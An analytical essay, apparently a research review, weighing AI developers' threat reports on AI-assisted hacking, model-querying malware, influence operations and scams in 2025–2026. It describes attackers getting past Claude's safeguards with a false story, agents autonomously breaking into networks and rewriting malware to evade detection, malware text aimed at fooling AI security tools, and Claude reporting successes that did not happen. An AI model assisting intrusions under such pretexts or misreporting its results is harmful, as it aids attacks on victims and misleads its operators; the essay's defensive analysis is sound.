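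Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could build something in-house. Saade suggested they might have wanted the publicity. Graham said they used Claude because American models were the best available. He also used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China, a policy Anthropic supports.

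Anthropic thus had commercial and political reasons to make the campaign sound important. But it also disclosed embarrassing details, including that the attackers got past Claude's training with a false story and that Claude invented results. The basic account is credible, especially after sworn testimony, but the size of the advantage Claude gave the attackers is still Anthropic's estimate.

### Malware that calls a model

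A week before the GTG-1002 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a table of five malware families with new AI features. Most of them query a model while running on the victim's computer. Antivirus software often looks for known pieces of malicious code, and there are fewer to find in a program that gets its commands from a model only after starting.

| Malware | What it uses a model for | Model | Status in November 2025 |
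|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Nothing, but it contains text meant to get past AI-based security systems | None | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code to avoid detection | Gemini Flash | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writing scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Not named | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writing commands that collect documents and system information | Qwen2.5-Coder | Observed in operations |
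| QUIETVAULT | Searching for more secrets after stealing software developers' credentials | AI tools already on the victim's computer | Observed in operations |

PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. One version was supposed to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour, but in the samples Google examined, the author had switched off the function that updates the code. The program also showed no ability to compromise a victim's device or network. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

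PROMPTSTEAL was less ambitious, but Google saw Russian hackers use it against Ukraine in June 2025. The hackers were APT28, the group called Forest Blizzard in the February 2024 disclosure. PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator while it queries the Qwen language model for commands, runs them without any check, and sends the results to the hackers' server. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, had reported the same malware as LAMEHUG.

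The BBC's summary of Google's findings, that the tools were not very successful and still in testing, is right for PROMPTFLUX but not for PROMPTSTEAL. But the commands PROMPTSTEAL requested from a model were simple enough for any competent programmer to write. The model may have helped disguise the malware, but it probably didn't let APT28 steal anything the group couldn't have stolen before.

The two programs also differed in whether the model's developer could cut off access. Google could block PROMPTFLUX from using Gemini. Qwen2.5-Coder is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so its developer, Alibaba, cannot ban a user who has a copy. APT28 used a copy on the AI platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen access credentials. Hugging Face could revoke the credentials, but the hackers could then run the model on their own computer.

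### What the 2025 cases establish

GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 both reached level four, with a model doing much of the hacking. Anthropic could see what Claude did but had less evidence of what happened to the victims. Claude sometimes claimed successes that had not happened, so its messages to the attackers are not proof of a break-in. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions by GTG-1002 but does not explain how, and it makes no similar statement about GTG-2002's 17 extortion targets.

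The evidence for PROMPTSTEAL depends less on a single company's word, because CERT-UA also reported it. The case is at least level three, because the hackers used the malware in a live operation. Google did not report what they took.

None of this shows that AI gave attackers new methods. Graham testified that GTG-1002 used no fundamentally new techniques, so the uplift was small by OpenAI's test, though it was large by Anthropic's. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, testified at the same hearing that the methods may not have been new but that using AI to coordinate them was a critical development.

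A few striking cases also cannot show how common such attacks were, a question Anthropic later examined in its study of 832 banned accounts. The cases do not show that a more capable model caused the change, either. The GTG-1002 report does not name a model version, and in Klein's timeline attackers changed their habits when Claude Code arrived. Some of the change may have come from connecting a model to tools, which a developer can do without improving the model itself.

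## How much did hackers achieve in the cases reported in 2026?

In September 2026 Anthropic described attacks by a Russian espionage group, affiliates of a criminal collective, a team of Chinese-speaking hackers and a lone hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause). All four reached level four on the success ladder, which means harm to a victim. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 had already reached that level in 2025, so the ladder can't show further progress. Any change since then has to appear in the number of victims, the speed of the attacks or the skill they required.

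### Two espionage groups

Anthropic calls the Russian group GTG-20006 and considers its findings consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The hackers most often targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, followed by companies that make military drones. They copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. They also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.

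Other victims were further from the war. The group took mail from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also targeted particular hotel guests by breaking into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described in July.

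GTG-20006 used Claude at every stage. Claude helped to find targets and set up phishing sites, ran commands on victims' systems, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The most unusual use was maintaining the malware. Spies normally use a tool until security products recognize it, then spend time building another. The group had AI agents watch for detection and rewrite the malware until security products stopped flagging it. People still made each targeting decision and revised the agents' instructions to refine workflows.

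The old cycle of detection and rebuilding is the closest this case comes to a "without AI" comparison. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden of that cycle onto defenders, but it qualifies its claim that attackers can now outpace new detections with "at least in theory". It does not say how long a rebuild took with Claude or before it.

The Chinese-speaking team, GTG-10007, specialized in finding software flaws and probably worked from Changsha. Agents took apart the software of network equipment, guessed where it might be weak, wrote attack code and tested it on lab copies, repeating this until something worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" unknown flaws in a month. Some may not have been real, since Claude had reported successes to GTG-1002 that turned out to be false. The evidence is firmer for a separate project on a major security product, in which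 the team confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own lab.

Another 13 unsupervised agents collected public military and policy documents on a schedule. The people mainly developed the system, read its output and joined break-ins once there was a way into a network.

The team's break-ins were less impressive than its research. The team targeted roughly 50 organizations, and Anthropic describes three successes. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also tried its attacks on several governments' equipment, but Anthropic does not report that any of these attacks succeeded.

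The team did hands-on work only against victims inside China, which is odd for an espionage team. The Southeast Asian records therefore presumably came from an automated workflow, although Anthropic does not explain this. Anthropic also does not say how many flaws the team used to find without Claude, so it gives no figure to support its judgment that Claude "meaningfully" sped up their research.

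### A criminal collective and a lone hacktivist

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large datasets and demanding money not to publish them. Anthropic groups several suspected affiliates under the label GTG-50014. One of them, a French speaker, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. This person used those finds, together with credentials leaked elsewhere, to get into most of their confirmed victims' systems.

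The affiliates stole large amounts of data. The terabyte they took from a technology company included millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a company that sells online software and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Such tokens can let a thief into an account without a password.

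Another break-in went from a token stolen from a developer to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Some other achievements are only claims by the criminals, such as the ability to control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

The operators often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding the valuable data behind a stolen login, and let it work out the steps. They still handled the extortion, but they may not have understood many of the systems they stole data from.

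Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were doing all of this before AI, but says that the scale and severity have increased. Three hours is fast, but Anthropic gives no times for ShinyHunters' earlier thefts, which would have been a natural baseline. It is therefore unclear how much faster the same criminals were with AI than before.

The hacktivist, GTG-50029, was a French speaker working alone who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The hacker used Claude to help write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and the attack succeeded on at least four sites. Agents also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Other stolen data included lists of party donors, a mailbox with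 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors.

The hacktivist combined these records with tens of millions of rows of data, much of it from older leaks, and built a dark web search engine for them. Anyone could use it to look up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement. This is the clearest harm in the four cases because the stolen data was available to people other than the thief. The hacktivist chose the cause and the targets, while agents did the scouting, reviewed code and checked one another's findings.

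Anthropic emphasizes that one person built the entire platform, and believes that campaigns like this one would previously have required a team. That is plausible, but programmers have built large systems alone before. Anthropic does not report how long the work took, which would be more informative.

Outsiders can check these accounts more fully than Anthropic's 2025 report on GTG-1002, which critics said lacked technical traces. This time Anthropic released network addresses or other traces for three of the four cases, all except the Changsha team's. It also contacted victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates. Defenders can use the traces to check whether the same intruders entered their networks, but they can't use them to measure how much Claude contributed.

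### What Google found

Google's four reports of 2026 cover a wider range of outcomes, including several programs with no known victims.

| Report | Case | What AI did | Reported result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | HONESTCUE | Wrote part of a malware program's code while the program was running | Samples that look like tests | 2 |
| February | COINBAIT | Probably wrote much of a fake cryptocurrency exchange site | A working kit for stealing passwords; no victim count | At least 2 |
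| May | PROMPTSPY | Chose taps and swipes on an infected phone | No victims described | 2 |
| May | CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote harmless filler code to disguise malware | Russia-linked hackers used them against Ukrainian organizations | 3 |
| May | Suspected Chinese group with agents | Looked for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform | No break-in described | 2 or 3 |
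| September | Credential campaign | Planned, built and ran a mass search for passwords and keys | Thousands of credentials stolen | At least 3 |
| November | exploit_agent | Turned software updates into attacks on computers that lacked them | Data stolen from an undisclosed number of victims | 4 |

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen government hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. It had found a tool advertised as creating autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone had used such abilities in real attacks. Anthropic had published its account of GTG-1002 three months earlier, so Google was probably describing only what it could see for itself.

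HONESTCUE, the most inventive program in the February report, sent Gemini a prompt for code that would download and run a second piece of malware. The prompt looked innocent on its own. Google thought one person or a small group with modest skills was still testing HONESTCUE.

The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones. The program sends Gemini a goal and a description of the phone's screen. Gemini returns the position of the next tap or swipe, and the malware carries it out. PROMPTSPY can also record a victim's PIN or lock pattern and block attempts to uninstall it. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the malware used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. The connection between the model and the phone was new, but it did not require the most capable AI. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in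 its Play store.

The May report also includes a rare comparison with working without AI. A North Korean group, APT45, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known software flaws and check attack code. Google judged that managing such a large collection of attacks would be impractical without AI. This is an estimate, but it identifies the task that AI made easier. Google did not report what the group did with the collection.

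In the credential campaign of the second quarter of 2026, an attacker took over part of an organization's cloud systems and gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker planned, built and carried out the campaign in under six hours. The agents ran the scans and fixed errors without waiting for a person. Since the attack came from the victim's own cloud, its traffic looked legitimate.

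CyberInsider reported that Google considered the campaign important for its speed and independence but did not regard the technique as new. An unused stolen password is at level three, but the organization that lost control of its cloud systems was arguably already harmed. Google also found a separate operation's server, which had a dashboard for sorting more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets.

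In November, Google declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Its main example was exploit_agent, a system run by Russian-speaking hackers. Software companies release updates to fix flaws, but an update can reveal where the flaw was. Matthews (2026) explained in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that exploit_agent analyzed updates, created attacks on the flaws they fixed, and tried those attacks on computers that did not yet have the updates. No hacker had to direct each step. Google found victims' data on the server, along with signs of a special interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

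Two months earlier, according to CyberInsider, Google had not yet seen attackers use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws without any human involvement. The November announcement is consistent with this, because exploit_agent attacked flaws that software makers had already found and fixed. Otto (2026) noted in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces, which should make them easier to detect.

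Whether "first" in that headline is accurate depends on how much human preparation an attack can involve and still count as automatic. In September, Anthropic had described attacks by the ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist that ran for hours or days with minimal human input. A claim of full automation is also little evidence of how much damage was done, and Matthews noted that Google did not disclose how many organizations exploit_agent had successfully attacked.

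Within nine months, Google's reports went from describing interest in agents to describing agents that stole data. Because the same team wrote them, these reports are better evidence of a change than a comparison between companies. But the later reports also cover other companies' AI tools, so Google was looking in more places. Luck also played a part in the discovery of exploit_agent, whose operators had left their server exposed. Even so, spies, criminals and a hacktivist all used agents successfully in 2026, whereas the 2025 reports had only two comparable cases. Agentic hacking has probably become more common, although neither company has published a count.

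### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic concludes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." It acknowledges that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The intruders used familiar methods, including stolen passwords, phishing, and attacks on equipment its owners had not updated.

The two statements are compatible if "sophisticated" refers to the amount of work. Without AI, a hacker would need a lot of helpers to attack many targets, even using known techniques. Anthropic makes roughly this argument when it writes that AI has closed the gap in labor and tools between state hackers and individuals. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, agreed in November that attackers were mostly exploiting known, unfixed problems, only much faster and on a larger scale.

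Anthropic's conclusion could also mean that attackers need less skill, but the evidence for that is weaker. Testing it would require attackers who were known to be unskilled before they had Claude. GTG-20006 probably belongs to an experienced state service. Two members of the Changsha team were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and communications. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributed the search for flaws to "two Chinese undergraduates." That phrase sounds more amateurish than Anthropic's description of a team with shared tools and several lines of work.

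The ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist are better candidates. The French-speaking affiliate exposed a server address and several working credentials, which suggests carelessness, though skilled people can be careless too. Anthropic presents the hacktivist as an example of AI turning low-level activists into advanced attackers, but offers no evidence of what this person could do before using AI. In its 2025 case of the novice who developed malware, Anthropic at least stated that the person had little coding skill.

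The six-hour credential campaign has a similar problem. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) attributes it to TeamPCP, a criminal group that had been compromising widely used open-source software since March. ITPro and CyberInsider mention only a financially motivated attacker. If SecurityWeek is right, the campaign shows what AI can do for a capable group, and we can learn little from it about beginners.

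A better argument for Anthropic's conclusion is that attack frameworks have become easy to get. In 2025, Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the framework was the hardest part of GTG-1002's system to build. By September 2026, anyone could download frameworks that did much of the same work, and the hacktivist used one. This lowers the skill an attack requires, even if the models stay the same. Anthropic does not say which model version each attacker used, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from better models.

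Autonomy reduces the work an attack takes, but skilled human direction still seemed to help. Anthropic observes that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises. GTG-20006 found drone secrets and diplomats' mail because of the targets it chose. A criminal scanning the whole internet would have found such valuable data only by luck.

The remark about novel techniques also needs careful reading, because a new flaw is different from a new technique. The WordPress flaw was undocumented but of a type that security specialists know well. An attack on an undocumented flaw may pass OpenAI's test of whether a model offers more than public sources do, which GTG-1002's familiar methods did not. That depends on whether Claude found the flaw or only helped to exploit it, which Anthropic does not specify.

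Google concluded that "the vast majority of successful intrusions" in 2025 still resulted from basic human and systemic failures, and the cases reported in 2026 don't show that AI is behind most break-ins. The AI-assisted attackers of 2026 also exploited many such failures, including passwords left in apps and software that hadn't been updated. A company that fixes these problems protects itself against attackers whether or not they use AI.

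### Why 14 of 42 is not a trend

The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, or 33 percent. A year earlier, GTG-1002 had got into "a handful" of roughly 30. If a handful means three to six, its success rate was 10 to 20 percent. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that hackers using Claude became about twice as successful in a year.

GTG-1002 targeted large companies and government agencies, many of which presumably have professional security teams. The hacktivist attacked political parties, think tanks and media outlets, and broke into at least four of their websites through the same flaw. A small party's website is probably easier to break into than a bank, with or without AI. The hacktivist's campaign also lasted a month, using stolen AI access keys, while Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks.

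The same calculation gives very different results for other groups that used Claude in 2026.

| Case | Targets, as counted | Successes, as counted | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | Roughly 30 organizations | "A handful" of confirmed break-ins | 10–20% |
| GTG-50029, hacktivist | 42 tracked entities | Internal access to at least 14 | 33% |
| GTG-10007, Changsha | Roughly 50 organizations | Three break-ins described | 6% |
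| GTG-20006, Russian spies | More than 20 organizations | Mail taken from at least eight | Up to 40% |
| GTG-50014, ShinyHunters affiliates | No total given | No total given | Unknown |

The rates in 2026 range from 6 to 40 percent, a wider gap than the one between the hacktivist and GTG-1002. Some of the variation reflects real differences between the groups and their targets, and some comes from how the rates were calculated.

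"Target" has no standard definition. For GTG-20006, Anthropic counts "more than 20" organizations that appeared in planning, scouting or live attacks. But it also reports that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organizations alone, so the total apparently leaves out some that were only scanned. Press coverage can add to the confusion, as when CyberScoop wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organizations, although Anthropic had said only that the group targeted them.

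Small changes in the definition of a target can greatly change the success rate. Suppose the hacktivist had also scanned 58 other websites and given up on them because they looked too well protected. Counting them would lower the success rate from 33 to 14 percent, although the same 14 organizations would have suffered the same thefts.

Successes are just as hard to count. "Internal access" may not mean the same thing as a "successful break-in," and three described cases may not be all that occurred. One success can also lead to many others. A ShinyHunters affiliate reached about 200 organizations through a single software supplier, which could count as one break-in or 200.

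The number of targets is an even less informative measure of what hackers achieved when they use agents, because attacking another target takes so little extra work. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 found one method that worked on an AI company and repeated it, with small adjustments, against about 30 such companies in roughly four days. Anthropic does not say how many of those attacks succeeded, but it does say that the criminal failed to reach the main goal, an unreleased Claude model.

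Even if the definitions matched, the numbers would be too small for a firm conclusion. If GTG-1002 got into five of 30 targets, the difference between that and 14 of 42 could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic's selection of cases adds another bias. It picked the most notable ones, so a campaign that succeeded unusually often was more likely to be included. Suppose ten hacktivists each attack 42 organizations with the same help from Claude. Nine get into three organizations each, and the tenth gets into 14. The overall success rate is about 10 percent, but if Anthropic publishes only the tenth case, readers see 33 percent. GTG-1002, however, attracted attention mainly for its automation, which a group can achieve even if most of its attacks fail.

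## Do influence operations and scams show the same change?

Success rates for hacking are hard to compare because "target" and "break-in" have no standard definition. Researchers who study propaganda do have a standard scale. Nimmo's 2020 Brookings Institution paper, *The Breakout Scale*, sorts influence operations into six categories by how far their content spreads. Nimmo later became an author of OpenAI's misuse reports, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use the scale.

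| Category | How far the content spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

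Most propaganda has to be public to work, so outsiders can check a rating of it, but a stolen email account usually leaves no public evidence.

Outsiders have corrected one of OpenAI's ratings. In October 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation it calls Stop News in Category Three, largely because several British websites appeared to be its partners. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the operation had probably exploited technical flaws to add its content to those sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Two a year later. Outsiders could not correct Anthropic's count of GTG-1002's break-ins in the same way.

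The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it persuades people. Brookings describes it as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in people's behavior. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that those changes are the only rigorous test of impact, and that researchers must compare them with what would probably have happened without the operation. The developers' reports contain no such comparison. A Category Four rating shows that an article got into the press, but not whether it changed any reader's mind.

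### New tools in old operations

By October 2025, Stop News had started making videos. Its operators had ChatGPT write a script in Russian. They split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT for a video prompt for each, apparently to use with another company's model, then had it translate the script into French. Some videos featured an AI-generated newsreader. Views on TikTok and YouTube ranged from under a hundred to 63,300 per video, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. The operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers.

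The same report describes a probably Chinese operation that posted about the Philippines, Vietnam and Hong Kong. OpenAI named it Nine—emdash Line, after China's "nine-dash line" in the South China Sea and the long dashes in its posts. Often the only replies came from the operation's own accounts. One account attacked Hong Kong's democracy activists, and another in the same network replied by praising them. OpenAI rated this operation Two as well.

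OpenAI concluded that the people it caught were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. They also increasingly used more than one model. A Russian operator writing about African politics asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Gemini. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish reports claiming that colleagues had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models that anyone can download.

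The Russian operator's campaign, No Bell, was one of two in OpenAI's February 2026 report to reach the low end of Category Four. African news sites published its articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who probably doesn't exist. One article argued that the president of Angola deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The operator said it was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team. The other campaign, Trolling Stone, defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its accounts commented on Rolling Stone's posts about music to complain about the magazine's coverage of the case. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but some regional news sites in Argentina appear to have run its articles.

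A third Russian campaign, Fish Food, got only a high Category Three rating, although it almost certainly had more readers. It supplied posts to Rybar, a network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A higher category does not always mean a larger audience, because small news sites count as mainstream media but huge Telegram channels don't.

Fish Food also provides the closest thing to an experiment in these reports. An operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different X accounts. Views ranged from 57, for an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, for an account with over 600,000 followers. Since the same model wrote all the tweets in one batch, OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The comparison can't show whether human writers would have done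 better, or whether a stronger model would have raised all six counts.

### Thousands of articles and few readers

Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026 and rated eight of them.

| Operation | What it produced with Claude's help | How far it got | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts (GTG-54004) | Batches of 50 tweets | One platform, no real audience | One |
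| Fake news network run from France (GTG-54002) | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Little visible engagement | Two |
| Malaysian election platform (GTG-84005) | Controls for about 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site | No sign of real communities | Two |
| Iranian exile opposition (GTG-84006) | An impersonated activist, AI avatars, Instagram posts | Its own media and accounts | Two |
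| Bangladeshi fake news (GTG-54006) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Matching videos on several channels | Three |
| Iranian state institutions (GTG-34001) | Campaign plans, manuals, posts | Sympathetic channels on several platforms | Three |
| Campaign directed from the UAE (GTG-84002) | Reports, profiles of critics, testimony for the UN | Several platforms, policy effect unknown | Three |
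| Radio in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001) | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | Daily FM broadcasts, local news outlets | Four |
| Russian state media (GTG-24015) | Articles and broadcast copy | From about 2,000 views on Telegram to live broadcasts | Not given |

The network run from France belonged to an advertising agency called LKM Company. It published in about 20 languages and changed its politics to suit whoever was paying. Sometimes it rewrote the same news story with opposite slants for different audiences. More than 250 fake commenters on X promoted the articles, mostly without success.

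Anthropic says it stopped this network before it could build an audience, which would partly explain the low rating. But the sites dated from mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onward, so the network probably had several months and thousands of articles with which to attract readers.

The Malaysian platform came from a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The company used Claude Code to build dashboards for running the fake accounts, and used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One dashboard showed millions of views for a senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify the figure, and some of the views may have been artificial, because the platform had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. Someone had requested a million for the prime minister.

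The radio operation got the highest of these ratings largely because it had a radio station. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had created and funded the station, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into scripts, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. Claude may have made the newsroom cheaper to run, but the station had already been on the air for years. Across all nine cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content by radio or television.

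Anthropic's ratings are not entirely consistent. It rated the Bangladeshi operation a Three but reported no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that posted the videos. Its accounts of the UN testimony also differ. In its summary of trends, Anthropic writes that speakers delivered ghost-written testimony at a live session of the Human Rights Council, but in the case study it writes that it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

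Google's evidence is consistent with the low ratings. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that influence operators were using Gemini for research, articles and code, but that none of these attempts had created "breakthrough capabilities". It had not found the resulting content online, so it had little chance to observe an effect. It did find that Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that had long been faking news videos, had apparently used AI to clone a real journalist's voice.

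### Audience as the limit

The output of the largest operations has grown a great deal. The pro-Azerbaijan network A2Z ran about 150 accounts in 2024. Two years later, the Malaysian platform managed about a thousand, and one person in rural Bangladesh was producing hundreds of fake stories. Reach has not grown at the same rate. A2Z's typical posts drew fewer than ten reactions, and most of the content Anthropic found in 2026 drew little or no genuine engagement.

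OpenAI's ratings have not risen steadily since October 2025. It gave two Twos that month, then a Three and two Fours in February. The campaign against American data centers in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) got a One, as did a China-linked campaign that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI found that the China-linked campaign had not spread beyond X. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted a self-styled expert community called the International Burke Institute. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated this operation a low Three, and that most of its posts got few views but its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

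In October 2026, OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating to Dark Clark, the Russian operation behind the sham research center in Latin America. AI wrote little of the operation's propaganda. If it had written more, this case would be the best evidence that AI is making propaganda more effective. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign content, although Antoniuk notes that they created fake leaked documents with it.

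Adding staff does not seem to remove the limit either. The person linked to Chinese law enforcement described a program of harassment and propaganda that combined AI models with a large workforce, including 300 operators in one province. One unit reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3 percent) got more than 300 shares or comments. A better model probably wouldn't find an audience just by posting more.

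Better writing might still help an operation get past editors. Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, and fluent text presumably made that easier. But a Ghanaian news site published one of No Bell's articles even though someone had garbled the text by deleting its long dashes, so at least that site did not require good prose.

If audience is what limits influence operations, the Breakout Scale is a poor way to detect better models or better safeguards. An operation whose account has no followers stays in Category One even if a model writes its posts twice as well, and it may also stay there if the model refuses to help. In October 2025, the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign,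 which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found YouTube videos from the campaign, the most popular of which had four views. The refusal did not cause the campaign's failure, and ChatGPT's help would probably not have prevented it.

Changes in models and safeguards should show up first in the resources an operation needs to produce content, such as the number of staff per article. Anthropic says some operators did work that would otherwise have required a whole office, but it has no staffing figures from before and after they began using Claude.

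Some operations also succeed without a large audience. The Iranian exile group had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live conversations with that person's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know about the impersonation. The group also built profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. A more capable model would make the impersonation more convincing, yet this operation is in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, the same category as the unread news sites.

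*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* identifies this weakness and proposes a framework that also accounts for individual conversations between people and AI. Anthropic had asked for something similar in April 2025. The Chinese harassment program is another example, since its reports claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not confirm most of those claims, but one targeted X account was under restrictions when its investigators checked.

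### Scams turn conversation into money

A scammer can profit from deceiving one person. Once that person replies, most of the remaining work is conversation, which chatbots do well. More capable models should therefore increase scammers' earnings more directly than they increase propagandists' influence.

The scams in OpenAI's October 2025 report were still fairly traditional. Networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria mainly used ChatGPT to translate and write messages. One Cambodian group invited people to WhatsApp chats in which half a dozen apparent investors discussed their profits. The scammers had written all the investors' messages and translated the whole conversation from Chinese at once. A center in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places.

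By February 2026, Date Bait, another scam that was probably Cambodian, had automated part of the conversation. It used social media ads to attract Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A flirtatious chatbot greeted them and sent them to Telegram, where people and software together persuaded them to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify.

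A second February case, False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers who could recover the money for a fee, and used ChatGPT to make a fake New York bar membership card. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings, so there is evidence of this scam from outside OpenAI. Both February scams probably reached level four on the success ladder. In August 2026, TechRadar reported that the latest group OpenAI had banned, in Poipet, Cambodia, combined romance and investment fraud with police impersonation.

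Anthropic reported the largest example, a Chinese app studio (GTG-15001) with more than 20 dating apps on which Claude ran about three in four profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. Once users ran out of free messages, they had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio hired people to make the video calls that Claude couldn't, and another company's model suggested replies for them to send.

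This case was much more automated than the romance scam of February 2025, whose operators mainly used ChatGPT as a translator. The evidence that it caused more harm is weaker, because Anthropic does not say how much anyone paid. Anthropic found that the case was larger in scale but used no new technique.

Scammers also need to reach people, and OpenAI thinks how a scam does this plays a significant part in its success, however much AI it uses. But a scammer can buy more ads with money taken from victims, while a propagandist with no readers has to ask the sponsor for more money.

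Income would also be a better test of safeguards than views. In nearly every sampled exchange, Claude stayed in character on the dating apps, even with some users who said they were seriously ill. Each chat looked like ordinary role-play, and the payment system was not visible to the model. Refusals therefore stopped almost nothing, and the main safeguard was the ban. A fall in the studio's income after the ban would show what the ban achieved, but Anthropic does not report whether income fell and may have no way of knowing.

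OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. This is encouraging, but the estimate compares the number of uses, not the money involved. A scammer can use a single prompt to write a message for thousands of phones, while someone who checks a suspicious text protects only one bank account.

### Why Anthropic's conclusions are stronger than OpenAI's

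OpenAI found in October 2025 that its models had given hackers no new abilities, and in February 2026 that AI-generated content did not determine how well scams and propaganda worked. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI had "collapsed" the gap in labor and tools between states and individuals. Several differences between the two companies' reports could explain why their conclusions differ.

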